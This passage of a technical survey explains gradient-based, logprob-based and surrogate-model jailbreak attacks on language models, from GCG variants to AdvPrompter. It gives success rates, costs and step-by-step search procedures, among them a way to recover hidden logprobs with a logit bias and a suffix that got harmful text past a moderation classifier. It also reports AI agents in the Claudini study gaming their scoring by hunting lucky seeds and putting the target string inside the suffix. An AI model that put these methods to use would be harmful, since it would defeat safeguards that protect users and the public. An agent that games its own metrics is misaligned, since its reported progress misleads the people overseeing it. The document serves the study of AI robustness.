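An attacker with the weights can compute gradients and can also measure the loss exactly, as many times as the hardware allows. Hayase and colleagues used nearly 400 times as many queries on open models as they allowed on closed models, where they capped spending at $1 per target string.

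An attacker with the weights can also feed tokens to the model directly. This matters because different token sequences can spell the same text. The attacks in *Claudini* work on token IDs, and some of the resulting suffixes may split into different tokens when entered as text. A text-only API could then pass the model a different input from the one the attacker optimized.

Some attacks change the embeddings instead of the tokens, as in the ten-step attack that Ciosek and colleagues ran. The attacker can then follow the gradient in small steps, for which the linear estimate is much better. With exact gradients, their attack succeeded on 35.6% of the HarmBench requests that Qwen3-4B would otherwise refuse. GCG succeeded on 5.0% with the same model, although the two tests used slightly different sets of requests. Since the altered embeddings don't correspond to any text, such an attack works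 only on a model that the attacker runs. It can show how fragile a model's refusals are, but it doesn't produce a prompt to use on other models.

The weights also let an attacker read and change the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Ciosek and colleagues describe one technique, Activation Addition, which records the difference between the activations for two contrasting prompts and adds it to the model's activations during generation. This can alter the model's behavior without a special prompt. Activations can also guide a search for prompts. AttnGCG, a variant of GCG, adds a term to the loss that rewards suffixes the model attends to closely while producing the target prefix.

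### Better searches with the same gradients

Several attacks from 2026 keep GCG's basic approach but change the steps around the gradient. *TAO-Attack* not only ranks tokens in a new way but also changes the loss to handle models that begin with the target prefix and then refuse. At first it adds a penalty for likely refusals after the prefix. Once the model produces roughly the prefix, the attack instead penalizes whatever it wrote next, which pushes the search toward other continuations.

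In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) change how an attacker uses the iterations. They look for a single suffix that works on many requests. GCG can search for one by adding up the losses and gradients for a set of training requests. A low average loss can then be misleading, because the search can keep reducing the loss on requests that already succeed instead of on the hard ones. The search can also get stuck in a poor region if it follows one suffix for 500 iterations.

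The BOSS method makes ten separate runs of 30 iterations and continues the four most promising for another 50 each, so the total is still 500. It judges suffixes by their average loss, their loss on the hardest requests, and the share of requests whose loss falls below a threshold. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, plain GCG succeeded on 43.7% of test requests, while BOSS reached 78.7% by using these criteria to choose both which runs to continue and the final suffix. Multiple runs explain only part of this improvement. BOSS reached 55.0% when it used the criteria only to choose which runs to continue, and 65.2% when it used them only to choose the final suffix. The suffixes also raised the average success rate on seven other models from 52.5% to 69.7%.

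Xiao (2026), in *TACS*, changes which of the measured candidates survives each iteration. GCG always keeps the one with the lowest loss, which may leave little room for improvement later. TACS gives each candidate $a$ the score

$$E(a) = L_{\text{now}}(a) + \beta\, L_{\text{first}}(a) - \gamma\, \Delta_1(a)$$

and prefers low scores. $L_{\text{now}}$ is the usual loss, $L_{\text{first}}$ is the loss on only the beginning of the target, and $\Delta_1$ estimates from gradients how much the next iteration could improve on the candidate. The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the weight of each term. A further correction keeps the search from relying too heavily on this score.

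On Llama-3-8B, TACS succeeded on 96.0% of requests and GCG on 20.5%. Without the look-ahead part of the score, TACS still reached 80.5%. Xiao also found that after about 350 iterations, GCG's loss kept falling but its success rate barely rose, which is further evidence that the target-prefix loss is an imperfect stand-in for success.

These methods are hard to rank across papers because even the results for unmodified GCG vary enormously. The table shows success rates on Llama-2-7B, the model most of these papers test.

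| Source | Test | Plain GCG | Modified attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | AdvBench, one suffix per request | 56% | – |
| Zou and colleagues | AdvBench, one suffix for all requests | 84% | – |
| Xu and colleagues | AdvBench, one suffix per request | 54% | 100% (TAO-Attack) |
| Najmuldeen and Mousavi | HarmBench, 150 iterations | 44% | – |
| Xiao and colleagues | HarmBench, one suffix for all requests | 43.7% | 78.7% (BOSS) |
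| Xiao | HarmBench, one suffix for all requests | 30.8% | 77.8% (TACS) |
| Ciosek and colleagues | HarmBench | 17.2% | 19.4% (predicted gradients) |

The papers use different requests, judges, and numbers of iterations and candidates. Even the BOSS and TACS papers, which share an author, a limit of 500 iterations and a batch of 128 candidates, report GCG results 13 points apart. I-GCG, a refinement of GCG, reached 100% on this model in Xu and colleagues' test but 29.8% in the BOSS paper's. A modified attack's advantage over GCG within one paper is therefore more informative than its success rate alone.

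### Attack algorithms designed by AI agents

*Claudini* automates the design of the optimizer that produces adversarial suffixes. AI coding agents started with a library of 33 published attacks, their results, and a script that scored any new attack under a fixed computing budget. The main agent was Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6. In each round, the agent studied earlier results, wrote a new optimizer, ran it and examined the outcome.

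One experiment targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. An attack succeeded if the model skipped its reasoning and labeled a harmful request safe. The agent developed its attacks on a single request, and the researchers then tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The best published attack succeeded on 48% of these, while the best attacks from two independent agent runs succeeded on 75% and 80%.

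A second experiment used Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model is processing. The agents had developed their attacks on smaller, unrelated models, with the goal of making them output random ten-token sequences. The best attacks made Meta-SecAlign-70B output the attacker's chosen word in all 50 test cases. The strongest published method succeeded 82% of the time, even after the researchers had tuned its settings automatically. This comparison is fairer than the one in the safeguard experiment, where the published results are reported without such tuning.

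The agents mostly recombined existing ideas and adjusted settings. The 80% attack, for example, starts from GCG, then merges up to seven of the best swaps and measures each combination, because swaps that are good separately may not work together. At regular intervals it also randomly changes a few tokens of the best suffix and searches again from there to escape dead ends. The researchers saw no fundamentally new algorithm, and the agents relied heavily on the library. Opus 4.6 got the loss on random targets down to 0.12 with all 33 attacks to draw on, but only to 2.12 when it started with just GCG and internet access.

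Some apparent progress was not real. Late in one run, the agent began searching for lucky random seeds and starting each attack from its previous best suffix. This cut the loss on the training request but didn't help on new ones. Another agent, running GPT-5.5, put the target in the suffix, which was long enough to contain it. The main comparison excludes that version.

*Claudini* also compared the published attacks on random targets with equal computation, using five models from 2023 and 2024. It removed components designed specifically for jailbreaking to test only the search. GCG's average loss was 4.43, AttnGCG's 3.76 and TAO-Attack's 3.26, which suggests that TAO-Attack's way of choosing tokens helps even without its special loss. MAGIC, which restricts the search to tokens with positive derivatives, did worse than GCG, with a loss of 5.18. The best agent-designed attacks reached 1.85.

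Tuning alone brought GCG down to 3.26, the same as TAO-Attack at its default settings. On Llama-2-7B, tuned GCG reached 3.05 and beat every other attack in the comparison, including those the agents designed. Many papers compare a new attack with GCG at its default settings, so part of the reported improvement may come from tuning. For the same reason, a gray-box attack that matches default GCG may still fall well short of what an attacker with the weights could achieve.

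## Searching with output probabilities alone

An attacker without gradients can change a suffix at random and use the target's output probabilities to decide which changes to keep. This works because logprobs show progress long before the model's text does. Suppose a change raises the logprob of "Sure" as the first word of the answer from −9 to −8. The model would then open with "Sure" about once in 3,000 answers instead of once in 8,100, so an attacker who reads one answer to each prompt will almost certainly see two refusals. An attacker who can read the logprob needs only one query per prompt to detect the difference, while counting would take tens of thousands of answers. In 30,000 answers to each prompt, "Sure" would come first about 4 times before the change and 10 times after it.

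Seven more gains of this size would raise the logprob to −1, and the model would then open with "Sure" in 37% of its answers.

### Why text attacks score whole prompts

Researchers who attacked image classifiers without gradients could estimate them instead. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, attacked classifiers that returned only a confidence score for each class. They raised one color value of one pixel by a tiny amount, lowered it by the same amount, and compared the two losses:

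$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $x$ is the image written as a list of numbers, $f$ is the loss, and $e_i$ is a list with a 1 at position $i$ and 0 everywhere else. The step $h$ was 0.0001. The result approximates the slope of the loss with respect to the number at position $i$ in $x$.

An image of 299 by 299 pixels in three colors has 268,203 numbers, so estimating a full gradient at two queries each takes 536,406 queries. Chen and colleagues avoided most of these queries by estimating the slopes for 128 numbers at a time and updating only those numbers. They also started with a coarser grid of changes and later concentrated on the parts of the image that had changed most. The attack was about as effective as a leading white-box attack, though slower.

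The smallest possible change to a text is to replace, add or remove a token, so an attacker cannot estimate a slope by changing a token by 0.0001. A slope would also add little, because a query with the new token already returns the exact loss for the new prompt. But that query covers only one swap, whereas GCG's gradient gives a rough estimate for all 640,000 swaps. A gradient-free attack on text therefore needs a score that takes little compute to measure and a search that makes good use of each measurement.

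### Choosing a score

The score that takes the least compute is the logprob of a single compliant word at the start of the answer. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) uses "Sure" for most models. The model generates only one token per candidate, and an ordinary API returns the logprob if "Sure" is among the likely tokens it lists. Other affirmative words, such as "certainly", worked no better. For R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG, the paper uses a different kind of prompt and raises the probability of "Step" instead.

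Zou and colleagues found a first-token target too loose. One token was enough for Andriushchenko and colleagues, possibly because they put the request and the suffix into a long handwritten template that also tells the model how to begin. A model that opens with "Sure" is probably following the template. While writing the template, they tested its rules one by one on GPT-3.5 Turbo, using the logprob to see which ones made "Sure" more likely.

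RAILS, the attack by Nurlanov and colleagues, scores a whole target prefix. Because the usual loss takes the earlier target tokens as given, a suffix can earn credit for making the third token likely even though the model would refuse at the first. RAILS adds a loss that takes account of what the model would actually write. For the $k$-th target token it is

$$\ell_k = \begin{cases} C & \text{if the model's own answer departs from the target before token } k \\ -\log p(y_k \mid a, y_{1:k-1}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

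where $a$ is the prompt, $y_k$ is the $k$-th target token, and "the model's own answer" means the one it gives when the software always picks the likeliest token. The constant $C$ is 100, far more than the loss on a single token normally reaches. The final score is 90% this loss and 10% the usual one.

The table shows the effect on two invented suffixes, with each loss averaged over the three tokens of the target. The model would refuse immediately with suffix A, but with suffix B it would write the first target token and then deviate from the target.

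| | Probabilities of the target tokens | Usual loss | Loss with penalty | RAILS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix A | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.84 | 67.4 | 60.8 |
| Suffix B | 0.6, 0.05, 0.3 | 1.57 | 34.5 | 31.2 |

The usual loss favors A, while RAILS favors B. In effect, RAILS targets the first token the model gets wrong and mostly ignores later ones until that token is right. The rest of the prefix still has a small effect because the usual loss makes up 10% of the RAILS score.

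The penalty made little difference. On Llama-2-7B, Nurlanov and colleagues measured a success rate of 80% with it and 77% without it. The parts of RAILS that pick its final prompts mattered much more.

Distribution Jailbreak, the attack by Fu and colleagues, needs no target word. It relies on a model tending to start its refusals in much the same way. Fu and colleagues compared the probabilities for the first token across many harmful requests and, separately, across many harmless ones. They scored the similarity of the distributions within each group on a scale from 0.5 to 1. On Llama-3-8B, harmful requests scored 0.975 and harmless requests scored 0.566. The difference was smaller on Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model, with scores of 0.741 and 0.521.

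The attack averages the first-token distributions for a set of harmful requests to get a typical refusal distribution, $P_{\text{ref}}$. It then looks for prompts whose own distribution $P$ is as far from this average as possible. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{v} P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{P_{\text{ref}}(v)}$$

The sum runs over the tokens $v$ in the vocabulary. The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are the same, and it grows quickly when $P$ gives a substantial probability to a token that is rare in refusals.

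Suppose refusals begin with "I" 80% of the time, "Sorry" 19% and "Sure" 1%. A prompt that changes these figures to 50%, 10% and 40% has a divergence of 1.18. The score would rise just as much if the model's preferred compliant opening were "Here" instead of "Sure", which is useful because models differ in how they begin compliant answers. But a prompt that changes the figures to 10%, 89% and 1% has a divergence of 1.17, even though it only replaces one way of refusing with another. Fu and colleagues recognize that a high divergence doesn't guarantee success, since the model may write something irrelevant.

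For this reason, their attack checks the model's real answers as well as the divergence. It ranks a pool of existing jailbreak templates by divergence and tries the highest-ranked ones on sample requests to see which work. It then adds a random suffix to the best template. In each of at most 20 rounds, it randomly changes some of the suffix's tokens to make a batch of variants and keeps the one with the highest divergence.

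According to HarmBench's classifier, the attack succeeded against GPT-4.1 on 97.3% of requests from AdvBench, 94.5% from StrongREJECT and 95.0% from JailbreakBench. Most of this success came from the templates. ReNeLLM, which uses a language model to rewrite the request and needs only text from the target, reached 93.0%, 78.9% and 80.0% on the same test sets. A high success rate on GPT-4.1 therefore didn't require logprobs, at least on AdvBench. The API for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, returns no logprobs, so Distribution Jailbreak estimated the distribution by sampling and succeeded on 53% to 64% of requests.

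### Random search and its starting point

Andriushchenko and colleagues use a very simple search:

1. Add a placeholder suffix of 25 tokens to the prompt and record the logprob of "Sure".
2. Pick a random position in the suffix and replace a few neighboring tokens with random ones from the whole vocabulary.
3. Query the model again. If the logprob of "Sure" has risen, keep the new suffix. Otherwise go back to the old one.
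4. Repeat for up to 10,000 iterations.

The number of tokens replaced at each iteration follows a fixed schedule and acts like the step size in gradient descent. If a run gets stuck, the attacker can restart it with different random choices. Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed up to ten restarts, but one was usually enough. Restricting replacements to Latin-script tokens made their results worse.

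With Llama 2's vocabulary, a suffix of 25 tokens allows 800,000 single-token swaps, so 10,000 iterations would cover only about 1% of them. The search can still succeed because it doesn't need the best swap. If 1 swap in 500 gives some improvement, 10,000 tries will produce around 20 improvements.

The score is essential to this process. Ciosek and colleagues tested suffixes of random tokens, chosen without scoring or search, and found them much less effective than optimized suffixes in every setting where the optimized ones worked at all.

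Random search is less effective when only a few strings work. Andriushchenko and colleagues also entered a competition to find hidden trigger phrases that the organizers had trained into five versions of Llama-2-7B. Each trigger was 5 to 15 tokens long and made the model comply with any request. Plain random search over the full vocabulary was very inefficient, so the team compared the models' embeddings to find tokens whose embeddings had changed unusually during training. This reduced the vocabulary from 32,001 tokens to between 33 and 480, depending on the model. The team won the competition by running random search over this shortlist, but they needed the models' weights to create it.

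The starting point can matter as much as the number of iterations. A suffix that works for one request often helps with others, presumably because part of its effect doesn't depend on the request. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore begin with easier requests, where "Sure" already has a relatively high logprob, and use the resulting suffixes as starting points for harder ones. They call this self-transfer.

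On Llama-2-7B, random search succeeded on about half of 50 AdvBench requests without self-transfer and on all of them with it, counting only attacks that a GPT-4 judge gave the highest possible score. On Gemma-7B, self-transfer raised the success rate from 84% to 100%. Random search alone already reached 100% on Llama-3-8B, where self-transfer mainly reduced the number of queries. Self-transfer barely helped on R2D2, where combining it with random search and the usual template reached only 12%.

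Hayase and colleagues found that the starting point also mattered in a harder task, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo had to output an exact harmful string. They started from a prompt that repeated the target string as often as would fit. For 28% of the 574 strings, this prompt worked without any search. When they instead used random starting prompts on the first 20 strings, the attack succeeded on only two.

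### Keeping more than one candidate

Plain random search keeps only its best suffix. If no small change to that suffix helps, the run is stuck, even if a slightly worse suffix from earlier would have led to a better one. GCQ, the attack by Hayase and colleagues, reduces this risk by keeping a buffer of the 128 best suffixes. In each round it takes the best one, makes many variants with one random token replaced, uses a surrogate model to choose a shortlist, and measures the shortlisted variants on the target. Any of these that beats the worst suffix in the buffer replaces it.

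The buffer also saves money by letting the attacker reject some variants early. GCQ's loss is a sum over the tokens of the target string, and no term can be negative. If the worst suffix in the buffer has a loss of 20 and a new variant's loss on the first three target tokens is already 21, the variant can't enter the buffer, so the attacker can stop measuring it. Hayase and colleagues found that stopping early cut the cost of the attack by about 30%.

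They also built a version that needs no surrogate. It tries one random replacement at every position in the suffix, finds the position where the loss fell most, and tries more replacements there. GCG spreads its measurements evenly over all positions, so it uses many of them where changes have little effect. On Vicuna-7B, this version did about 30% better than the original GCG for the same number of loss measurements, even though its replacements were entirely random. This supports the view that a gradient is useful to GCG but not essential.

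In each iteration, RAILS makes 1,024 variants of the current suffix and moves to the best of them, even if it is worse than the current one. This can get the search out of a dead end, and RAILS keeps a record of every suffix it has measured, so the earlier one isn't lost. On average, the first successful jailbreak came after 12 iterations (about 12,000 measurements) on Vicuna-7B, 61 on Llama-3-8B and 173 on Llama-2-7B.

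When the search ends, RAILS picks 100 suffixes from the record. Half are those with the lowest loss, and the other half are the best suffixes from randomly chosen iterations. It includes the second half because the suffixes with the lowest loss are often near copies of each other, so if one leads to a refusal, the rest probably will too. RAILS then generates a full answer with each suffix, has a classifier judge the answers, and uses up to 20 of the successful suffixes in the final attack.

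On Llama-2-7B, RAILS succeeded on 80% of requests with all its parts and on 42% without the penalty, the selection from the record, or the multiple final attempts. With only one final attempt, it still succeeded on 78%, so the selection accounts for most of the improvement.

Much of that improvement probably comes from reading the answers. In a separate comparison, picking the 100 suffixes by low loss alone gave a success rate of about 78% at the judging stage, and the mixed selection gave 86%. Variety helped, but even the less varied set did well once a classifier had checked 100 complete answers. An attacker who saw only logprobs could use the loss to find promising suffixes but couldn't run this check to see which ones worked.

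Working without gradients also makes it easier to attack several models at once. GCG's gradients are tied to one model's vocabulary, so they are hard to combine across models that split text into different tokens. RAILS can instead run the same text through each model with that model's own tokenizer and add up the losses. It gives more weight to the models that the suffix hasn't yet jailbroken. The goal is a suffix that also works on models outside the group.

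### Building a suffix one token at a time

*Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues, 2024) introduces BEAST, an attack that writes a suffix from left to right instead of revising a finished one. It uses beam search, which extends several partial texts in parallel. With a beam of 15, BEAST keeps 15 partial suffixes and draws 15 possible next tokens for each. It scores the resulting 225 candidates by how likely they make the target prefix, keeps the best 15, and repeats the process until the suffix has 40 tokens.

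BEAST draws the next tokens from the target's own predictions of how the user's message might continue, so its suffixes read more naturally than GCG's and fewer are caught by filters that look for improbable text. The attack is also fast. It succeeded on 89% of 100 AdvBench requests against Vicuna-7B with one minute per request on a single GPU, and on 66% in ten seconds with a smaller beam.

On Llama-2-7B, the one-minute success rate was only 9%, which Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. One possible reason is that BEAST never revises earlier tokens and considers only tokens to which the model assigns fairly high probability, which may exclude the odd strings that work on a well-trained model.

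BEAST also needs more access than an ordinary chat API provides. Such an API returns probabilities only for the model's answer, after the software has marked the end of the user's message. BEAST needs probabilities for the next token inside the user's message, which an attacker can easily get from an open-weight model but generally not from a commercial chat service.

### Short lists and unstable numbers

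Most of these attacks work best with a complete set of exact logprobs, but commercial interfaces that return logprobs give them for only a few tokens, and the values fluctuate. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, surveyed OpenRouter, which gives access to more than 500 models. Of the endpoints they could reach, 23% returned logprobs, always for between 5 and 20 tokens.

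Chauvin and colleagues use logprobs to detect when a provider has changed a model. When a token is missing from the top-20 list, they give it the lowest logprob shown. This would be risky in a jailbreak search because, while "Sure" was missing from the list, its score would rise whenever the 20th token became more likely, even if "Sure" itself had become less likely.

Attackers can work around a short list. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that a suitable prompt is often enough to bring "Sure" into the top 20, and the search can then proceed normally. Distribution Jailbreak doesn't require any particular token to be on the list, but the lists for different prompts have to overlap. Fu and colleagues found more than 300 distinct tokens across the top-20 lists for plain harmful requests, but fewer than 100 with a jailbreak template. Without that overlap, the divergence would depend heavily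 on the tiny probability that the attack assigns to missing tokens. For example, a token that has a probability of 5% but is missing from the refusal distribution adds about 0.5 to the divergence if the attack assigns it a probability of one in a million there, and about 1.2 if it assigns one in a trillion.

Logprobs also vary between identical requests. Andriushchenko and colleagues sent GPT-4 Turbo the same query 1,000 times at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. The logprob of the most likely first token varied over a range of about 0.1, and that of the fourth most likely over a range of about 0.6. Chauvin and colleagues saw similar fluctuations in GPT-4.1 over two weeks. They explain that a provider processes many customers' requests together, which slightly affects the arithmetic for each, and may send successive requests to different hardware.

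*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, 2026) reports that this variation is large for tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 or 1. Small variations near 0 can still mislead an attacker, because the search uses the logarithms of the probabilities. For example, a change from 0.0001 to 0.0002 raises the logprob by 0.7. The GPT-4 Turbo results fit this pattern, since the rarer token moved less in probability but more in logprob.

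This noise does less harm to a search when the candidates' losses are far apart. Hayase and colleagues measured the loss of one prompt 1,000 times on GPT-3.5 Turbo, with a target string of eight tokens, and found a standard deviation of 0.068. The losses of the best and worst suffixes in their buffer usually differed by at least 3, so they decided not to correct for the noise, which would almost never make a bad suffix look like a good one.

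Noise can still affect the order of suffixes with similar losses. If 128 suffixes are spread over a range of 3, neighbors differ by only 0.024 on average, which is less than the noise's standard deviation. GCQ can tolerate some wrong rankings because it keeps all 128. Random search with a single suffix is more vulnerable to noise. If it records a value for the current suffix that is too good, it will reject real improvements that are too small to beat that value. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the noise made their search less effective, although it still mostly succeeded.

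An attacker can reduce noise by repeating each query and averaging the results. Suppose two suffixes truly differ by 0.05 and the noise follows a normal distribution with the standard deviation that Hayase and colleagues measured. With one query per suffix, the attacker would rank them wrongly about 30% of the time. Averaging 16 queries per suffix would cut this to about 2%, but the search would need 16 times as many queries.

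Noise can also affect the finished attack. When Hayase and colleagues retried their successful prompts, about 90% produced the target string again.

Safety classifiers can be easier targets for this search because some return a full set of scores. Hayase and colleagues attacked OpenAI's moderation service of early 2024, which gave each text a score between 0 and 1 for every category of harm. They used the sum of the scores as the loss and looked for one suffix that would keep any harmful text from being flagged. After 2,000 requests, they had a 20-token suffix that got 99.2% of 554 new strings past the service, although about a third of the full set of strings had passed without any suffix. These scores were also slightly noisy, with a standard deviation of 0.0004 around a mean of 0.02.

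### How a logit bias revealed hidden logprobs

Attackers could once get around the short lists almost completely with logit bias, a setting that adds a chosen number to a token's logit. Until March 2024, the logprobs OpenAI returned reflected this bias, so an attacker could push a rare token onto the list, read its altered probability and calculate the original one.

Suppose a token has probability $p$ and the attacker adds a bias of $b$ to its logit. This multiplies the token's weight in the softmax by $e^b$ and leaves the other tokens' weights unchanged. The API then reports the probability

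$$p_b = \frac{p\,e^{b}}{p\,e^{b} + (1 - p)}$$

and solving for $p$ gives the correction that Hayase and colleagues used:

$$p = \frac{p_b}{e^{b}(1 - p_b) + p_b}$$

If a bias of 9 raises a token's reported probability to 30%, its original probability was about 0.00005, or a logprob of −9.8. Even if the token was originally far outside the top five, the attacker learns its probability as accurately as if it had been on the list.

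The bias has to be large enough to put the token on the list, but not so large that the reported probability is close to 1, where rounding destroys the information. GCQ set the bias to minus the target token's logprob under an earlier suffix. The new suffix differed from that one by a single token, so the target's probability had probably not changed much, in which case the bias would raise it to around 50%. This worked on the first try more than 99% of the time.

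The number of queries depended mainly on the length of the target string. The API applied the same bias throughout an answer, but each target token needed its own. Hayase and colleagues therefore measured the tokens one at a time, adding the earlier part of the target to the prompt each time. Fully measuring one suffix against an eight-token target took eight queries.

The same feature could reveal the logits of the entire vocabulary, up to the constant that doesn't affect probabilities. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes a method in which every query includes one fixed reference token. The attacker raises the reference token $r$ and several other tokens onto the list together. If $a_v$ is the reported logprob of token $v$ and $b_v$ is its bias, then

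$$z_v - z_r = (a_v - b_v) - (a_r - b_r)$$

where $z_v$ and $z_r$ are the original logits. With five logprobs per query, one goes to the reference token and four are new, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries. A more efficient version uses linear algebra to recover five new logits per query. A jailbreak search needs only a few tokens' logprobs, so it wouldn't have to pay for the whole vocabulary.

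After OpenAI stopped the bias from affecting the returned logprobs, attackers could still use a slower method from *Language Model Inversion* (2023), which recovers probabilities when the API returns only the chosen token. The attacker sets the temperature to zero, so the model always picks the most likely token, and finds the smallest bias that makes it pick the target token instead. That bias equals the gap between the target's logit and the highest one. If the most likely token is "I" with a logprob of −0.1, and "Sure" needs a bias of 9.2 to overtake it, then "Sure" has a logprob of −9.3.

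The attacker can find this bias by binary search, which halves the possible range with each query. Locating a bias between 0 and 20 to the nearest 0.01 takes 11 queries. A search that needs thousands of measurements would therefore take about 11 times as many queries as one with direct access to the logprob, and more if the target has several tokens.

Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, show that this kind of interface can reveal even the constant that probabilities leave undetermined. The gaps between the numbers a computer can store get wider as the numbers get larger, so when the software adds a bias to a logit, the rounding depends on the logit's size. By choosing biases that make two tokens almost tie, an attacker can work out both original logits from the model's choices in at most 52 queries, provided the logits stay the same between queries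 and the attacker knows roughly what range they lie in. The method worked on all 128 test inputs for a small open model, Qwen3-0.6B, in each of three widely used programs for running language models. The constant helps someone copy the model's final layer, but it doesn't help an attacker compare jailbreak prompts.

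## Using another model's gradients

An attacker who works only from the target's logprobs has to send the target every prompt that needs a score, and most of those prompts turn out to be useless. The attacker can instead score some of them on a second model running on their own hardware. This takes computing time, but it gives exact losses and gradients for that model, and no provider sees the prompts that fail there.

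Attackers use a second model in three main ways. In a pure transfer attack, they optimize a prompt entirely on a surrogate, a local stand-in for the target, and then send the finished prompt to the target. In a filtering attack, they use the surrogate to generate possible changes to the prompt and the target's logprobs to choose which ones to keep. They can also use the target's scores to train a language model to write attack prompts.

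### Sending a finished prompt

Pure transfer requires the least access, because the target only has to return text. In 2023 Zou and colleagues optimized prompts on open Vicuna models and tried them on commercial chatbots. Hayase and colleagues cite success rates for these prompts of 46% on GPT-4, 66% on Google's Bard and 2% on Claude.

*PAL* (Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why an attack on one model often works on another. Many models have similar architectures, train on text from the same web crawl, or even start from the same base model. Developers also train open models on the answers of commercial ones. Vicuna's developers, for example, trained it on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online, which may explain why it was a better surrogate for GPT-4 than for Claude.

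Pure transfer does much worse when the attacker wants one exact answer. Hayase and colleagues used GCG on Vicuna-13B to optimize suffixes for producing exact harmful strings, but none of them worked on Vicuna-7B. Suffixes optimized on Vicuna-7B also scored 0% on Vicuna-13B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 2B. Many answers count as success in an ordinary jailbreak, but to produce an exact string, the target must rank the right token first at every position, so a small difference between the two models can make the attack fail.

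### Letting the target choose

GCG uses gradients to shortlist token swaps and the loss to choose among them. An attacker can therefore get the shortlist from a surrogate and only the loss from the target. PAL, the attack by Sitawarin and colleagues, works as follows:

1. Attack the surrogate with a white-box optimizer, and use the resulting suffix as the starting point.
2. Compute the surrogate's gradient and draw 128 candidate suffixes from the shortlist, as GCG does.
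3. Measure the surrogate's loss on all 128 and keep the best 32.
4. Send these 32 to the target to get its loss and its answers.
5. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss on the target.
6. Optionally, fine-tune the surrogate on the target's answers so that it behaves more like the target on such prompts. Then return to step 2.

Step 4 needed many queries because OpenAI's API returned only five logprobs per position. Getting the logprobs of other tokens with a logit bias took two queries per target token. For 32 candidates and an average target prefix of 18 tokens, one round would have taken 1,152 queries, so a budget of 25,000 would have allowed only 21 rounds. PAL therefore drops a candidate as soon as the target model's answer differs from the target prefix, and compares only those whose answers match it the longest.

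Sitawarin and colleagues tested PAL on 50 AdvBench requests, with Vicuna-7B as the surrogate and up to 25,000 queries per request. Two researchers labeled each answer and counted only those that were clearly harmful and useful to the attacker. The table compares PAL with two other attacks, RAL and TAP. RAL removes the surrogate and picks candidates at random. TAP needs only the text of the target's answers, which a language model reads to keep rewriting the request.

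| Attack | Llama-2-7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL, with fine-tuning | 42% | 84% | 74% |
| PAL, without fine-tuning | 48% | 78% | 70% |
| RAL | 26% | – | – |
| TAP | 4% | 80% | 58% |

On Llama-2-7B, the surrogate raised the success rate from 26% to 48% with the same query budget. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, PAL's 84% success rate amounts to only two more requests than TAP. TAP's figures for that model and for Llama-2 come from its own paper, which used a slightly different success criterion. PAL had a clearer advantage in cost on GPT-3.5 Turbo, averaging $0.40 per successful jailbreak compared with TAP's $1.34. Fine-tuning the surrogate added three successful requests on one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and two on the other but lost three on Llama-2, so it's unclear whether this step helps.

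GCQ, the attack by Hayase and colleagues, uses only the surrogate's loss, not its gradient. In each round against GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a text-completion model rather than a chat model, the surrogate scored 8,192 random variants of the best suffix in the buffer, and the target scored only the best 32 of them.

The surrogate was Mistral 7B, a base model with no safety training. It can serve as a filter because it only has to predict which variants make the target string more likely, and its mistakes only waste queries. A pure transfer attack from such a model would make little sense, because it has no refusals to overcome.

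Feedback from the target greatly improved results on exact strings. With Vicuna-13B as the surrogate and Vicuna-7B as the target, pure transfer succeeded on 0% of the strings and GCQ on 38.8%. When Vicuna-7B was its own surrogate, GCQ succeeded on 79.1%, about twice as many. Vicuna-13B was a much better surrogate for Vicuna-33B, where using it reduced the success rate only slightly, so some models are much closer to each other than others even within one family.

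On GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, GCQ succeeded on 79.6% of 574 strings for at most 10 cents each, and on 86.0% for at most 20 cents. These prices depended on a favorable starting prompt, which contained the target string and solved 28% of the strings before any search. The search then solved about 72% of the remaining strings for at most 10 cents each. When it started from random prompts instead, the attack succeeded on only 2 of 20 strings.

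Success also depended on the length of the string. The attack succeeded on 97.9% of strings that were no longer than the 20-token prompt. The researchers then retried 39 longer strings that had failed, using a 40-token prompt and a budget of $2 per string. The attack succeeded on all 39, at an average cost of 41 cents each.

An attacker who starts from a prompt containing the harmful text already has that text, so this attack doesn't extract new information from the model. It matters more when other software acts on the model's output, for example by running a command in it. GCQ and PAL obtained their logprobs through the logit-bias method that OpenAI blocked in March 2024, so an attacker could no longer repeat these tests at the same price.

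### Training a model to write the prompts

PAL and GCQ start a new search for each request. *AdvPrompter* (Paulus, Zharmagambetov et al., 2024) instead trains a language model to write a suffix for any request. This model starts as the base version of Llama-2-7B, and its training alternates between two steps.

In the first step, the program builds a suffix for each training request one token at a time. The prompt writer suggests 48 next tokens for each of four partial suffixes, and the program favors those with the lowest loss. In the second step, the program fine-tunes the prompt writer on these suffixes, so later searches begin with better candidates.

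For a request $x$ and a suffix $q$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(q) = -\sum_{t} \frac{1}{t}\log p(y_t \mid x, q, y_{1:t-1}) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{t} \log p_{\text{base}}(q_t \mid x, q_{1:t-1})$$

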